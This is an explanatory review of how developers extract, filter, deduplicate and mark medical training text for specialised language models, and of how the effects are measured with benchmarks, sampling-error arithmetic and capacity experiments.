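# Cleaning and curating domain text for specialised language models: methods and measured effects

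## Domain corpora and how curation is tested

Developers train a specialised language model largely on text from one field, such as medicine, law, finance or astronomy. This text is the model's corpus. A medical corpus can include journal articles, textbooks, hospital notes and web pages. Much of this material is repetitive, badly extracted from its source files and uneven in quality, and some of it is false. Curation is the work developers do to address these faults before training. They extract the text, select documents, remove duplicates, score quality, look for errors and choose the mix of sources. They sometimes also have another language model rewrite the documents.

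Every curation step costs money, and most discard some text. To find out whether a step is worthwhile, researchers train one model on the curated corpus and another on the raw corpus, meaning the text before that step, and give both the same tests. The raw text has often already gone through some general cleaning, so each comparison measures the gain over one particular starting point.

### Tokens, pre-training and two routes to a medical model

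Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method builds this vocabulary before training by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until it reaches a preset size, such as the 30,000 entries of BERT, a general model that Google released in 2018. Rare words are split into pieces. BERT's vocabulary, which comes from Wikipedia and books, splits "naloxone" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven, as Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) show in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. They built a new vocabulary from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, which keeps both words whole and shortened the average input on one question-answering dataset from 343 tokens to 293. Token counts are therefore a fair way to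 compare amounts of text only between models that share a vocabulary.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting missing or next pieces of text, called tokens. An encoder predicts missing tokens. For BERT, the training program picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, replaces a few with random tokens, and has the model recover the originals. A decoder predicts the next token from the ones before it, and so can generate text. In *Natural Language Processing for Digital Health*, a review of the medical literature, Sarker, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that encoders still did better at labelling work, such as marking every drug name in a document, while decoders suited summarising and tasks with few examples. Encoders usually go through their corpus several times during training and large decoders about once, so duplicates and errors affect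 them differently.

Developers can build a medical model by pre-training from scratch on medical text or by pre-training an existing general model further on medical text, which is called continued pre-training. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods for encoders. Their from-scratch model, PubMedBERT, scored 81.16 on a set of biomedical tasks, against 80.34 for BioBERT, which continues from BERT. Most large medical decoders use continued pre-training because training one from scratch is so expensive. Meditron and Me-LLaMA, for example, both continue from Meta's Llama 2. A general model has probably already been trained on a good deal of medical text, so a continued pre-training experiment measures what the curated corpus adds to an unknown amount of earlier medical text. Training from scratch avoids this problem, but it is further from how people build large medical decoders.

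### Kinds of medical text and their faults

Biomedical language models are commonly trained on PubMed abstracts, which numbered over thirty million in 2020, with more than a million added each year. Many entries are empty or nearly so. Gu and colleagues dropped every abstract under 128 words, which cut their collection from over 4 billion words to 3.2 billion. Adding full papers from the open archive PubMed Central raised the total to 16.8 billion words. Full papers are noisier than abstracts, and the archive is a skewed sample because research funders' policies influence which papers enter it.

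Textbooks pack a lot of information into little text. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 18 English medical textbooks totalling only 12.7 million tokens, yet two physicians found enough evidence in them to answer 88 of 100 sampled US exam questions. The books were all PDFs, so the team had to convert them with optical character recognition (OCR) and then correct misspellings. Clinical guidelines are usually written carefully, but they go out of date. A new edition can reverse the previous one's advice while old copies stay online.

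Hospital notes are terse and full of abbreviations, clinicians often copy passages from one day's note to the next, and the notes contain private details that hospitals must remove or protect. Their language also differs from that of research papers. Gu and colleagues found that two encoders with clinical notes in their training text scored 77.29 and 76.27 on tasks taken from PubMed, hardly better than plain BERT at 76.11. Medical text covers several domains, and text that suits one task may do little for another.

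Web pages cover the widest range of topics and styles but also contain the most low-quality text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, built French medical encoders from three general web collections. Filtering for medical documents with a topic classifier left less than a tenth of each collection. The remaining text still included shop pages and general wellness articles that mention medical terms only in passing, as well as page boilerplate and, in the PDFs, OCR errors.

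### One pipeline from start to finish

*MedXIAOHE* (2026) is ByteDance's medical model for text and images, and its developers have described its training data in some detail. They started from a model in Seed, ByteDance's general-purpose family, and continued its pre-training on about 640 billion tokens. Of these, 310 billion came from the public web, 280 billion from licensed books and papers (mostly scans that needed OCR), 28 billion from images of lesions and 22 billion from open datasets. The developers ranked the web data lowest in quality.

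The cleaning has three stages. The first, hash-based deduplication, converts each text into a short fingerprint and finds repeats by comparing fingerprints instead of whole documents. The second uses simple rules to filter and reshape the remaining text, for instance by splitting long documents into chunks with a sliding window. The third is a quality classifier built with fastText, a small and very fast text-classification tool.

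To train that classifier, the developers sampled documents that had passed the earlier stages, labelled them as high or low quality, and trained a first version. They then ran it on a fresh sample, had a stronger language model check its labels, and retrained it on an equal mix of good and bad examples from the checked set. They repeated this until the classifier was accurate enough. The method is a variant of label-and-distil, in which a large model labels a sample of documents and a small model trained on those labels classifies the whole corpus. Running the large model on hundreds of billions of tokens would be too expensive.

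The web data also goes through light deduplication, model-based quality filtering, text cleaning and then a second deduplication. The second pass makes sense because pages that differ only in their menus become identical once cleaning removes the menus.

To check whether the corpus covered medicine evenly, which cleaning does not show, the developers built a five-level tree of 1.4 million medical entities and looked for them in the whole corpus, a search that took about 20 hours. The counts showed where coverage of rare diseases was thin, so they could rebalance the data and collect more. They also generated question-and-answer pairs from a knowledge graph of textbooks and papers, and selected among them partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Finally, they grouped similar examples into clusters and trained on the tightest clusters first, on the theory that a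 coherent sequence causes less interference than a random shuffle.

The finished MedXIAOHE model answered 97.88% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test of US medical exam questions, against 96.39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. This comparison does not measure the effect of the fastText filter, because the two models have different foundations and MedXIAOHE went through further training on reasoning examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training. Measuring the effect of one cleaning step requires two models that differ only in that step.

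### The matched-token comparison

It is hard to compare models trained on raw and curated text fairly, because curation nearly always changes the amount of text as well as its quality. Suppose a filter keeps 10 billion of 30 billion tokens, and a team trains one model for a single pass over each version. The curated model trains on a third as many tokens, so it may score lower even if the filter picked the better text. Rewriting, by contrast, can add text to the corpus, so a gain may come from the extra text rather than from better quality.

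A matched-token comparison removes this confusion by training every model on the same number of tokens, so that only the choice of text differs. To test their filters this way, Huang and colleagues trained one encoder design from scratch on each candidate corpus for 20 billion tokens. Their raw corpus had already passed language identification, rule-based quality filters, deduplication and the medical topic classifier, so the experiment tests what further selection adds to fairly clean text.

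An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows why comparisons between corpora need to control for training length. PubMedBERT scored 81.16 when trained on abstracts only. Adding full papers gave 81.01 with the same amount of training and 81.50 with 60% more. The full papers may have contributed to the higher score, but the extra training alone could account for it, and the comparison has no abstracts-only model trained for as long.

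When curated and raw corpora are compared at a fixed token budget, a curated corpus smaller than the budget has to be repeated, and a raw corpus larger than the budget is only partly used. The result holds for that budget, but a developer with enough compute to train on all the raw text might still benefit from the text that curation discards.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on medical curation comes from a few tests. MedQA, from Jin and colleagues, takes its English questions from US medical licensing exams and practice tests. A typical question describes a patient (a 27-year-old man with painful urination, a recent trip and a list of laboratory results) and gives four possible causes. MedQA has 12,723 English questions, including 1,273 in the test set.

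*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 much shorter questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, also with four options, covering 21 subjects. The total includes 6,150 test questions and 4,183 development questions. Some evaluations use the development set instead of the test set, as the MIRAGE benchmark does according to *Mix-of-Granularity* (2024), so the number of questions behind a MedMCQA score depends on which set was used.

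Each question in *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) asks about a research finding, such as whether statins before heart surgery reduce a certain complication, and comes with the paper's abstract minus its conclusion. The model answers yes, no or maybe. The dataset includes 1,000 hand-labelled questions, 500 of them kept for testing. Always answering "yes" scores about 55%, and a single human annotator reached 78%. Some later papers, including *SEMA-RAG* (2026), use nearly the same name for a much harder test that withholds the abstract.

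*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. Researchers usually select six medical subjects from it, with 1,089 questions in total. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists them as Professional Medicine (272 questions, from US licensing exams), Clinical Knowledge (265), College Medicine (173), College Biology (144), Anatomy (135) and Medical Genetics (100).

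Two other test collections are used for encoders. One is BLURB, from Gu and colleagues, which combines 13 English datasets in six task types, including finding the names of genes and diseases, extracting relations between drugs, and answering questions. Most are scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true items it found. The overall score averages the six types equally, so sentence similarity, which has a single dataset with 20 test pairs, counts for a sixth of it. When Gu and colleagues added full papers to the training text, the overall score fell from 81.16 to 81.01 entirely because of this dataset. If its score had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen by about 0.17.

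DrBenchmark (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) is the French counterpart, with 20 tasks whose test sets range from 10 to 1,766 items. Huang and colleagues dropped the noisy tasks, kept seven, and rescaled the scores on each task to run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, so a large gap on that scale can reflect a small difference in F1.

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on the exam benchmarks, whereas the best system in 2020 got 36.7% on MedQA. The benchmarks can still distinguish between the much smaller models used in most curation experiments, though some models' training data may have included the questions.

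### Sampling error

A benchmark score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a large imaginary pool and asks how far the score would move with another draw. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On MMLU Professional Medicine, 60% correct on 272 questions gives $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 272} \approx 0.030$, or about 3 points. A 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's underlying accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 66%. The same calculation for the other exams:

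| Test | Questions | Standard error at 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Medical Genetics | 100 | 4.9 points |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 272 | 3.0 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 2.2 points |
| MMLU, six medical parts | 1,089 | 1.5 points |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 1.4 points |
| MedMCQA, development set | 4,183 | 0.8 points |

Comparing two models' scores involves the standard error of each. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of a single score, and a gap on Professional Medicine would have to exceed 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. But models in a curation study answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question.

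Suppose the raw model gets 163 of the 272 questions right and the curated model 174, a gap of 4 points. Only questions that exactly one model gets right contribute to the gap. If there are 31 of these and the curated model gets 21 of them right, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points and the gap just passes the usual 95% threshold. If there are 101 and the curated model gets 56 right, the standard error is 3.7 points and the gap could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the totals, which are the same in both.

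For such papers, readers can fall back on a rule from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the question-by-question standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, the smallest convincing gap on Professional Medicine is about 6 points. Two models that differ only in their corpus probably agree more often than Wang's typical pair, so the rule is likely to be somewhat strict here. Having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller gaps detectable. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points when the models are compared separately, 8 when they are compared question by question, and 2 to 4 when the answers are also averaged.

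None of this accounts for random variation in training itself. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders ten times on each of the three smallest BLURB datasets because scores varied so much with the random starting point. Pre-training is too expensive to repeat like that, and when a study pre-trains only one model per corpus, its error bars leave out the variation between pre-training runs.

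## How the choice of text changes what a model knows

A benchmark score is an indirect measure of a corpus. If one model answers a question about warfarin correctly and another gets it wrong, it is hard to tell how often the relevant fact appeared in each model's training text, or in how many wordings. To study how models learn facts from text, researchers therefore invent facts, insert them into the training text a known number of times, and test whether the model has learned them.

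### Exposures and the capacity ratio

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When a training sentence gives someone's birthday and the model predicts the date badly, training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right date more probable. One such update is rarely enough. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to pre-training and tracked the model's predictions. Knowledge built up through many small updates, whose effects decayed unless the fact appeared again. Learning a fact therefore depends on the number of exposures, meaning the number of times the fact occurs during training. A single pass over a corpus can contain many exposures to a common fact and only one to a rare fact.

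*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses biographies of invented people to measure how much a model can store. Each person has a name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program drew the attributes at random, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge. It then wrote each biography by choosing one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the order. A model could therefore be trained on 1,000 biographies of the same person with almost no repeated paragraphs.

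Because the attributes are random, the information in them can be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. (The working city follows from the employer and adds nothing.) Multiplying these gives about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The capacity ratio is the number of bits a model has stored divided by its number of parameters:

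$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the 160 million possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible attribute combinations. The terms $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average loss on the names and on the attributes. Loss falls as the model gives the correct text more probability, and reaches zero when that probability is 1. Dividing it by $\ln 2$ converts it into bits. The formula counts all 47.6 bits per person for a model with perfect recall, where $p_2 = 0$, and none for a model that only guesses. Filler such as "received mentorship and guidance" does not enter the formula.

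Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per person, and at least 1 bit after 100. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. The facts about a million people, including their names, total about 55 million bits, so a model of roughly 30 million parameters can learn them all if it trains for long enough. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which is more than they believe English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

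Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained on random strings and counted everything the model had memorised, whereas the biography experiments count only facts, which the model has to pick out of varied sentences. At either figure, a model can hold only a tiny fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in two thousand. It therefore has to lose most of the detail it reads, and the make-up of the corpus affects which details it keeps.

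### Varied wording and real text

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. The capacity ratio was only slightly lower, and the models could continue the original sentences. But even after training on question-and-answer pairs about half of the people, they could answer almost no questions about the other half. Models trained on varied biographies could retrieve most of the stored facts in the same test. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as the condition for learning a fact rather than just a sentence. This is one reason developers rephrase source documents with a language model before training.

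Invented biographies are much tidier than real training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made the method more realistic by inserting 2,048 invented facts, each paraphrased in many documents, into ordinary web text. Accuracy on questions about the facts was at chance with no exposures and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from 20 exposures to 100 helps about as much as going from 200 to 1,000.

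In their main experiment, they trained models on two languages at once and measured how much reading a fact in one language helped a model answer questions about it in the other. For a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was worth 5.9%. On this evidence, adding English guidelines to an Arabic medical corpus would teach a small model very little that it could use in Arabic, at least during pre-training.

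How often a fact appears in the training text does not fully determine whether a model knows it. In *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing models' knowledge back to their training text, models forgot 5.2% of facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of facts that appeared one to ten times. When in training a fact first appeared may also have mattered. Model size matters too. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. The number of parameters and how well the training data covered the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within a single family. A small medical model therefore needs more text on a topic to match a large model's recall.

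### What junk text does to useful facts

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed useful text with junk. One-eighth of the training tokens were biographies of a modest number of people. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so any one of them appeared about once or less. Training with junk lasted eight times as long as training without it, so each person in the useful text appeared 100 times in both cases. Even so, the junk reduced the capacity ratio for those people by a factor of up to 20.

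| Training text | Exposures per useful person | Capacity for useful facts, against no junk at 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | up to 20 times lower |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 7/8 highly repetitive text | 100 | unchanged |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 300 | unchanged |

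Longer training recovered most of the loss, but the run with 1,000 exposures took 80 times as long as the run without junk.

The gap would be wider if both models were trained on the same number of tokens. Without the junk, the same number of tokens would have given each person in the useful data 800 exposures instead of 100. Based on the results at 100 and 1,000 exposures, a model trained without junk would store between 1 and 2 bits per parameter, which is 20 to 40 times the figure of about 0.05 for the model trained on the mixture.

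The junk in this experiment was grammatical, cleanly formatted and no less accurate than the useful text. It was junk only because its facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a random product's serial number. A medical corpus has plenty of similar material, such as reference lists, trial registration numbers, clinic telephone numbers and one patient's laboratory values. Filters for bad grammar or garbled characters would leave most of it in.

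When the seven-eighths instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, the model's capacity for useful facts did not change. Text the model has already learned seems to take very little capacity away from new facts, although training on it still uses computing time.

The 20-fold figure comes from a single junk share and from biographies whose facts are unrelated to each other. Real low-quality pages share vocabulary, grammar and many facts with good ones, so the effect on a medical corpus is probably smaller. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) used real text but defined junk differently, as social-media posts chosen partly for being popular and short. All four models got worse as the share of junk rose. The posts had as rich a vocabulary as the control text, so dull or repetitive wording cannot explain the decline.

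### Marking good sources

The last two rows of the table show a simple fix. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography and left the junk unchanged. The loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. They did not tell the model what the token meant. Their explanation is that the model can use the token to identify which text is worth learning, and they suggested that developers could get the same benefit by putting a web address such as wikipedia.org in front of each document.

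*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real web text. They put the site's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and used plain documents for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without the prefix. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten general tests, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the prefix cut the data needed by a third. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the prefix apparently only has to mark which documents belong together.

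As an alternative, the same study filtered the text, training only on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, which gave a score of 56.0. But the developers of the web collection had already filtered it with that classifier, so there was little poor text left to remove. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and sampled 1,000 questions per test, which gives the average a standard error of about half a point. Sampling error could therefore just about explain a one-point gain, although similar gains at other model sizes and on two other web collections make this less likely.

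Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the result with Gao and colleagues' recipe, but they did get a gain by leaving a random 10% of documents unmarked throughout training. With full web addresses as prefixes, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.8 against 46.7 when the test prompt included five worked examples, and 46.9 against 46.7 without examples. Prefixes with a quality score from 3 to 5, or with a broad topic and format label, did not help.

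*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, attributed the failure of the quality scores to their being too coarse. With scores given to one decimal place as prefixes, the model matched the result of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion, as it did with web addresses. Using both prefixes together gave no further gain by the end of training.

An experiment with artificial grammars provides a likely explanation for the dependence on worked examples. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences from 32 sets of rules and, for some models, prefixed half the training sequences with tokens that revealed which rules applied. Given the first five tokens of a sequence and no prefix, a model trained without prefixes continued it correctly 81% of the time,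 while models trained with detailed prefixes did so at most 7% of the time. Given 25 tokens, the models trained with prefixes did as well or slightly better. A model trained to identify the source from a marker is worse at inferring it from a short text. If the same holds for medical exams, markers should help more on MedQA's long patient descriptions than on MedMCQA's short questions.

Developers have started to use the method anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes prefixes giving each document's content type, language, domain and source. The developers of Biomed-Enriched, a scored collection of biomedical articles, also tried prefixes. On news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information during pre-training, and recommended that developers stop removing it during preprocessing. That advice is easy to follow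 in medicine, where journal names, publication dates and document types are usually available before extraction removes them.

### What a filter does to one fact

The effect of a filter on a single fact takes only arithmetic to work out. Suppose a raw corpus of 10 billion tokens mentions a particular drug interaction 20 times. A filter keeps 2 billion tokens, and 18 of the 20 mentions survive. If the developer trains on 10 billion tokens either way, the raw model reads its corpus once and the curated model reads its smaller corpus five times:

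$$\text{raw: } 20 \times \frac{10}{10} = 20 \text{ exposures} \qquad \text{curated: } 18 \times \frac{10}{2} = 90 \text{ exposures}$$

Models in the biography experiments stored about 1 bit per parameter at close to 90 exposures, and 20 exposures is far below that level. The filter also removed 8 billion tokens of other text, some of it presumably junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense.

The gain is smaller than 4.5 times, though, because the 90 exposures are 18 passages used five times each, while the raw model was trained on 20 different passages. Biographies repeated word for word gave models knowledge they could recite but not use, and 18 wordings fall somewhere between that case and 90 different ones. If several of the 18 passages are copies of each other, as often happens in hospital notes, there is even less variety.

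The model sees other facts less often after filtering. This filter keeps a fifth of the tokens, so a fact gains exposures only if more than a fifth of its mentions survive. A fact with 20 mentions of which four survive still gets 20 exposures, now from four passages. If one survives, it gets five, and if none survives, the curated model never sees the fact. Rare diseases are an obvious risk, because much of what is written about them may be in case reports and patient forums that score badly for quality. The average benchmark score can rise even if the model no longer learns about such topics.

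The benefit of filtering also shrinks as the training budget grows. With enough training, a model sees common facts hundreds of times even in the raw corpus, and multiplying those exposures further adds less and less as accuracy approaches its ceiling. Filtering therefore helps most when the training budget is small and the corpus is diluted.

### How much data is quality worth?

Facts are only part of what a model learns. To put a value on clean text for prediction in general, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term to a standard formula for a model's loss:

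$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss after pre-training, and perplexity is $e^L$. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $Q$ is the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1 for fully clean text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited clean data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to experiments. The exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how quickly loss falls as model size, data and quality increase. With $Q = 1$ the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, which Google DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 models in 2022.

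To find the exponents, the team trained small decoders on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens of web text, after replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. When a quarter of the documents were damaged this way, they set $Q$ to 0.75. The fit to 63 runs, covering seven levels of damage and three corpus sizes with three repetitions each, gave $\beta = 0.396$ and $\gamma = 0.401$. A second set of 63 runs on English-to-German translation, with blanks in place of random tokens, gave $\beta = 0.250$ and $\gamma = 0.173$.

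The exchange rate between quality and quantity follows directly. For a model of fixed size, two corpora give the same loss when $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ is the same for both:

$$D_1^{\beta}Q_1^{\gamma} = D_2^{\beta}Q_2^{\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D_1}{D_2} = \left(\frac{Q_2}{Q_1}\right)^{\gamma/\beta}$$

Raising quality from $Q_1$ to $Q_2$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by $(Q_2/Q_1)^{\gamma/\beta}$. For web text, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1.01, so raising quality from 0.8 to 1 is equivalent to adding 25% more data. A team with 10 billion tokens of medical text, a fifth of it damaged in extraction, would gain as much from repairing the damaged text as from finding another 2.5 billion tokens of the same mixed quality. For translation, the ratio is 0.69, so the same repair is equivalent to adding 17% more data.

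An exponent close to 1 means that damaged documents contributed almost nothing, so 10 billion tokens at quality 0.8 were about as useful as 8 billion clean ones. Deleting the damaged fifth would therefore save a fifth of the computing time but would not make the model noticeably better. Improvement requires repairing the damaged text or replacing it with clean text. In the translation runs, the damaged examples still had some value, so deleting them without replacement would have made the model slightly worse.

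Simple theories give an exponent of 1 or more for the effective amount of data. In the fitted formula, that exponent is $\gamma/\beta$, which for web text is almost exactly 1, as the simplest theory predicts. Subramanyam and colleagues compare the theories with $\gamma$ instead, and read its low value as a sign that models tolerate corruption better than theory predicts.

Poor quality adds less to the loss as the corpus grows. With the fitted constants, halving $Q$ from 1 to 0.5 adds about 0.13 to the loss at 1 billion tokens and about 0.05 at 10 billion. Cleaning therefore matters more for a small specialised corpus than for a large general one.

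The formula rests on limited evidence. Each task used one model size, so the runs tested the second term but not the first. The text was damaged at random and by a known amount, whereas a developer with real medical text has to estimate $Q$. Random tokens also resemble bad OCR more than they do the other faults of medical text, such as a fluent page recommending a withdrawn drug, which would count as perfectly clean.

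### Removing medical text

Another way to measure what medical text does for a model is to train one without it. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to test whether developers could keep dangerous abilities out of a model by filtering its training data. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

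In one study, researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained a classifier to recognise medical text. They compared two ways of using it. Document-level filtering drops every page the classifier labels medical. Token-level filtering removes only the medical passages within each page, in the strictest version by replacing each medical token with a placeholder. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each filtered version and on the unfiltered text.

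Rathi and Radford expressed the damage from filtering as lost compute. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical papers against training compute, then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to have the same loss as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting compute about 7,000-fold, and removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it about 30-fold. Both factors grew with model size.

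The largest models were also tested on multiple-choice exams. After filtering, they scored near chance (25%) on MedQA and MedMCQA. Their biology scores fell slightly under token-level filtering, and their scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not fall noticeably. When answering common health questions in free text, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, as judged by a language model.

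The gap between 30 and 7,000 shows how much medical knowledge reaches a model through pages that are not mainly about medicine, such as a news story about an outbreak or a farming article that mentions food poisoning. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 similarly learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They also found that their filter became much weaker when they deliberately added a few errors to its labels, so even a little leftover medical text taught the models a good deal. Developers who build a medical corpus by selecting medical documents miss these scattered passages, though a general model they start from has probably already been trained on them.

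Rathi and Radford's experiment is strong evidence that a model's medical ability depends on medical text, which neither biology nor general text can replace. It does not show that adding more or better medical text would bring gains of similar size. They compared almost no medical text with the ordinary amount. This covers the steep beginning of the learning curve, whereas continued pre-training starts further along. Their filter also selected text by topic, not quality, so the result does not show whether careful guidelines teach a model more than careless web pages.

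The 7,000-fold figure also needs careful interpretation, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. The exam results are easier to interpret, but they cover only the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because smaller models scored too low even without filtering.

Rathi and Radford ran one small test of adding medical text while building their classifier. They pre-trained one pair of small models on FineWeb-Edu and another pair on a mix in which half the tokens came from PubMed. The PubMed text raised the classifier's F1 at spotting medical tokens from 0.830 to 0.834 on the validation set, which was mostly academic papers, and lowered it from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages.

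## Extracting and cleaning the text itself

Filters and deduplication programs work on plain text, but medical sources come as PDFs, scans, XML files, web pages and hospital records. Extraction turns each file into a training document. Because it comes first, its mistakes affect every later step. A quality filter may reject a good guideline because the extractor garbled it, and no later step can restore a table that the extractor dropped.

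### PDFs and scans

A PDF records single characters with their fonts and positions, but not which characters form a paragraph or which column comes first, as Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) explain in *olmOCR*. An extractor that reads straight across a two-column journal page joins half a sentence from the left column to half a sentence from the right, and a model trained on the result learns continuations that no author wrote.

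Scanned pages contain no stored characters, so developers need text recognition. Recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image of the page and writes out the text in reading order. Such models can make text up. When Poznanski and colleagues gave models only the page image, the models tended to complete unfinished sentences and to invent longer passages where the image was unclear. Also supplying the text fragments and positions stored in the PDF greatly reduced this, but a scan has no such fragments.

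The most common failure of their own system was endlessly repeating one word, line or paragraph. This is easy to catch because the output runs past a length limit, and the program can then try the page again. An invented sentence is much harder to catch because it reads well, and a medical model would learn from it as if it had been in the paper.

Their system uses a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 260,000 pages that GPT-4o had transcribed. Converting a million pages costs about \$190, compared with more than \$6,200 using GPT-4o. For a corpus like MedXIAOHE's, which has 280 billion tokens, mostly from scanned books and papers, this difference largely determines which tool a developer can use.

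### How many errors recognition leaves

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, includes an estimate of its error rate. Its developers ran simple detectors over every document to find stray symbols, capitals in the middle of words, digits inside words and words without vowels. The detectors flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned books and 0.26% of the words in a clean, transcribed collection. Subtracting the second figure, which gives the rate of false alarms, leaves an estimated 1.57% of words damaged, or about eight on a 500-word page.

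The median document had 1.59% of its words flagged as errors, and the worst had 20.89%. Deleting whole documents would have removed a lot of good text with little noise, so the developers filtered out bad lines instead. Other projects use small models to find errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes two, one that scores whole documents and a slower, more precise one that marks individual tokens, so that a developer can send only the damaged passages for repair.

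It is less clear how much this noise harms a model. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (Todorov and Colavizza, 2022) tested Dutch, English, French and German text and found that models diverged further from their clean-text counterparts as recognition quality fell, although divergence does not translate directly into exam scores. With small corpora, simple word-vector models held up better than transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large models.

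The formula from Subramanyam and colleagues is only a rough guide, because they scrambled half the tokens in some documents and left the rest intact. If each damaged word meant losing only that word, a 1.57% error rate would be like losing 1.57% of the corpus, which is negligible. The effect is probably somewhat larger, since a damaged word also spoils the context for the words after it.

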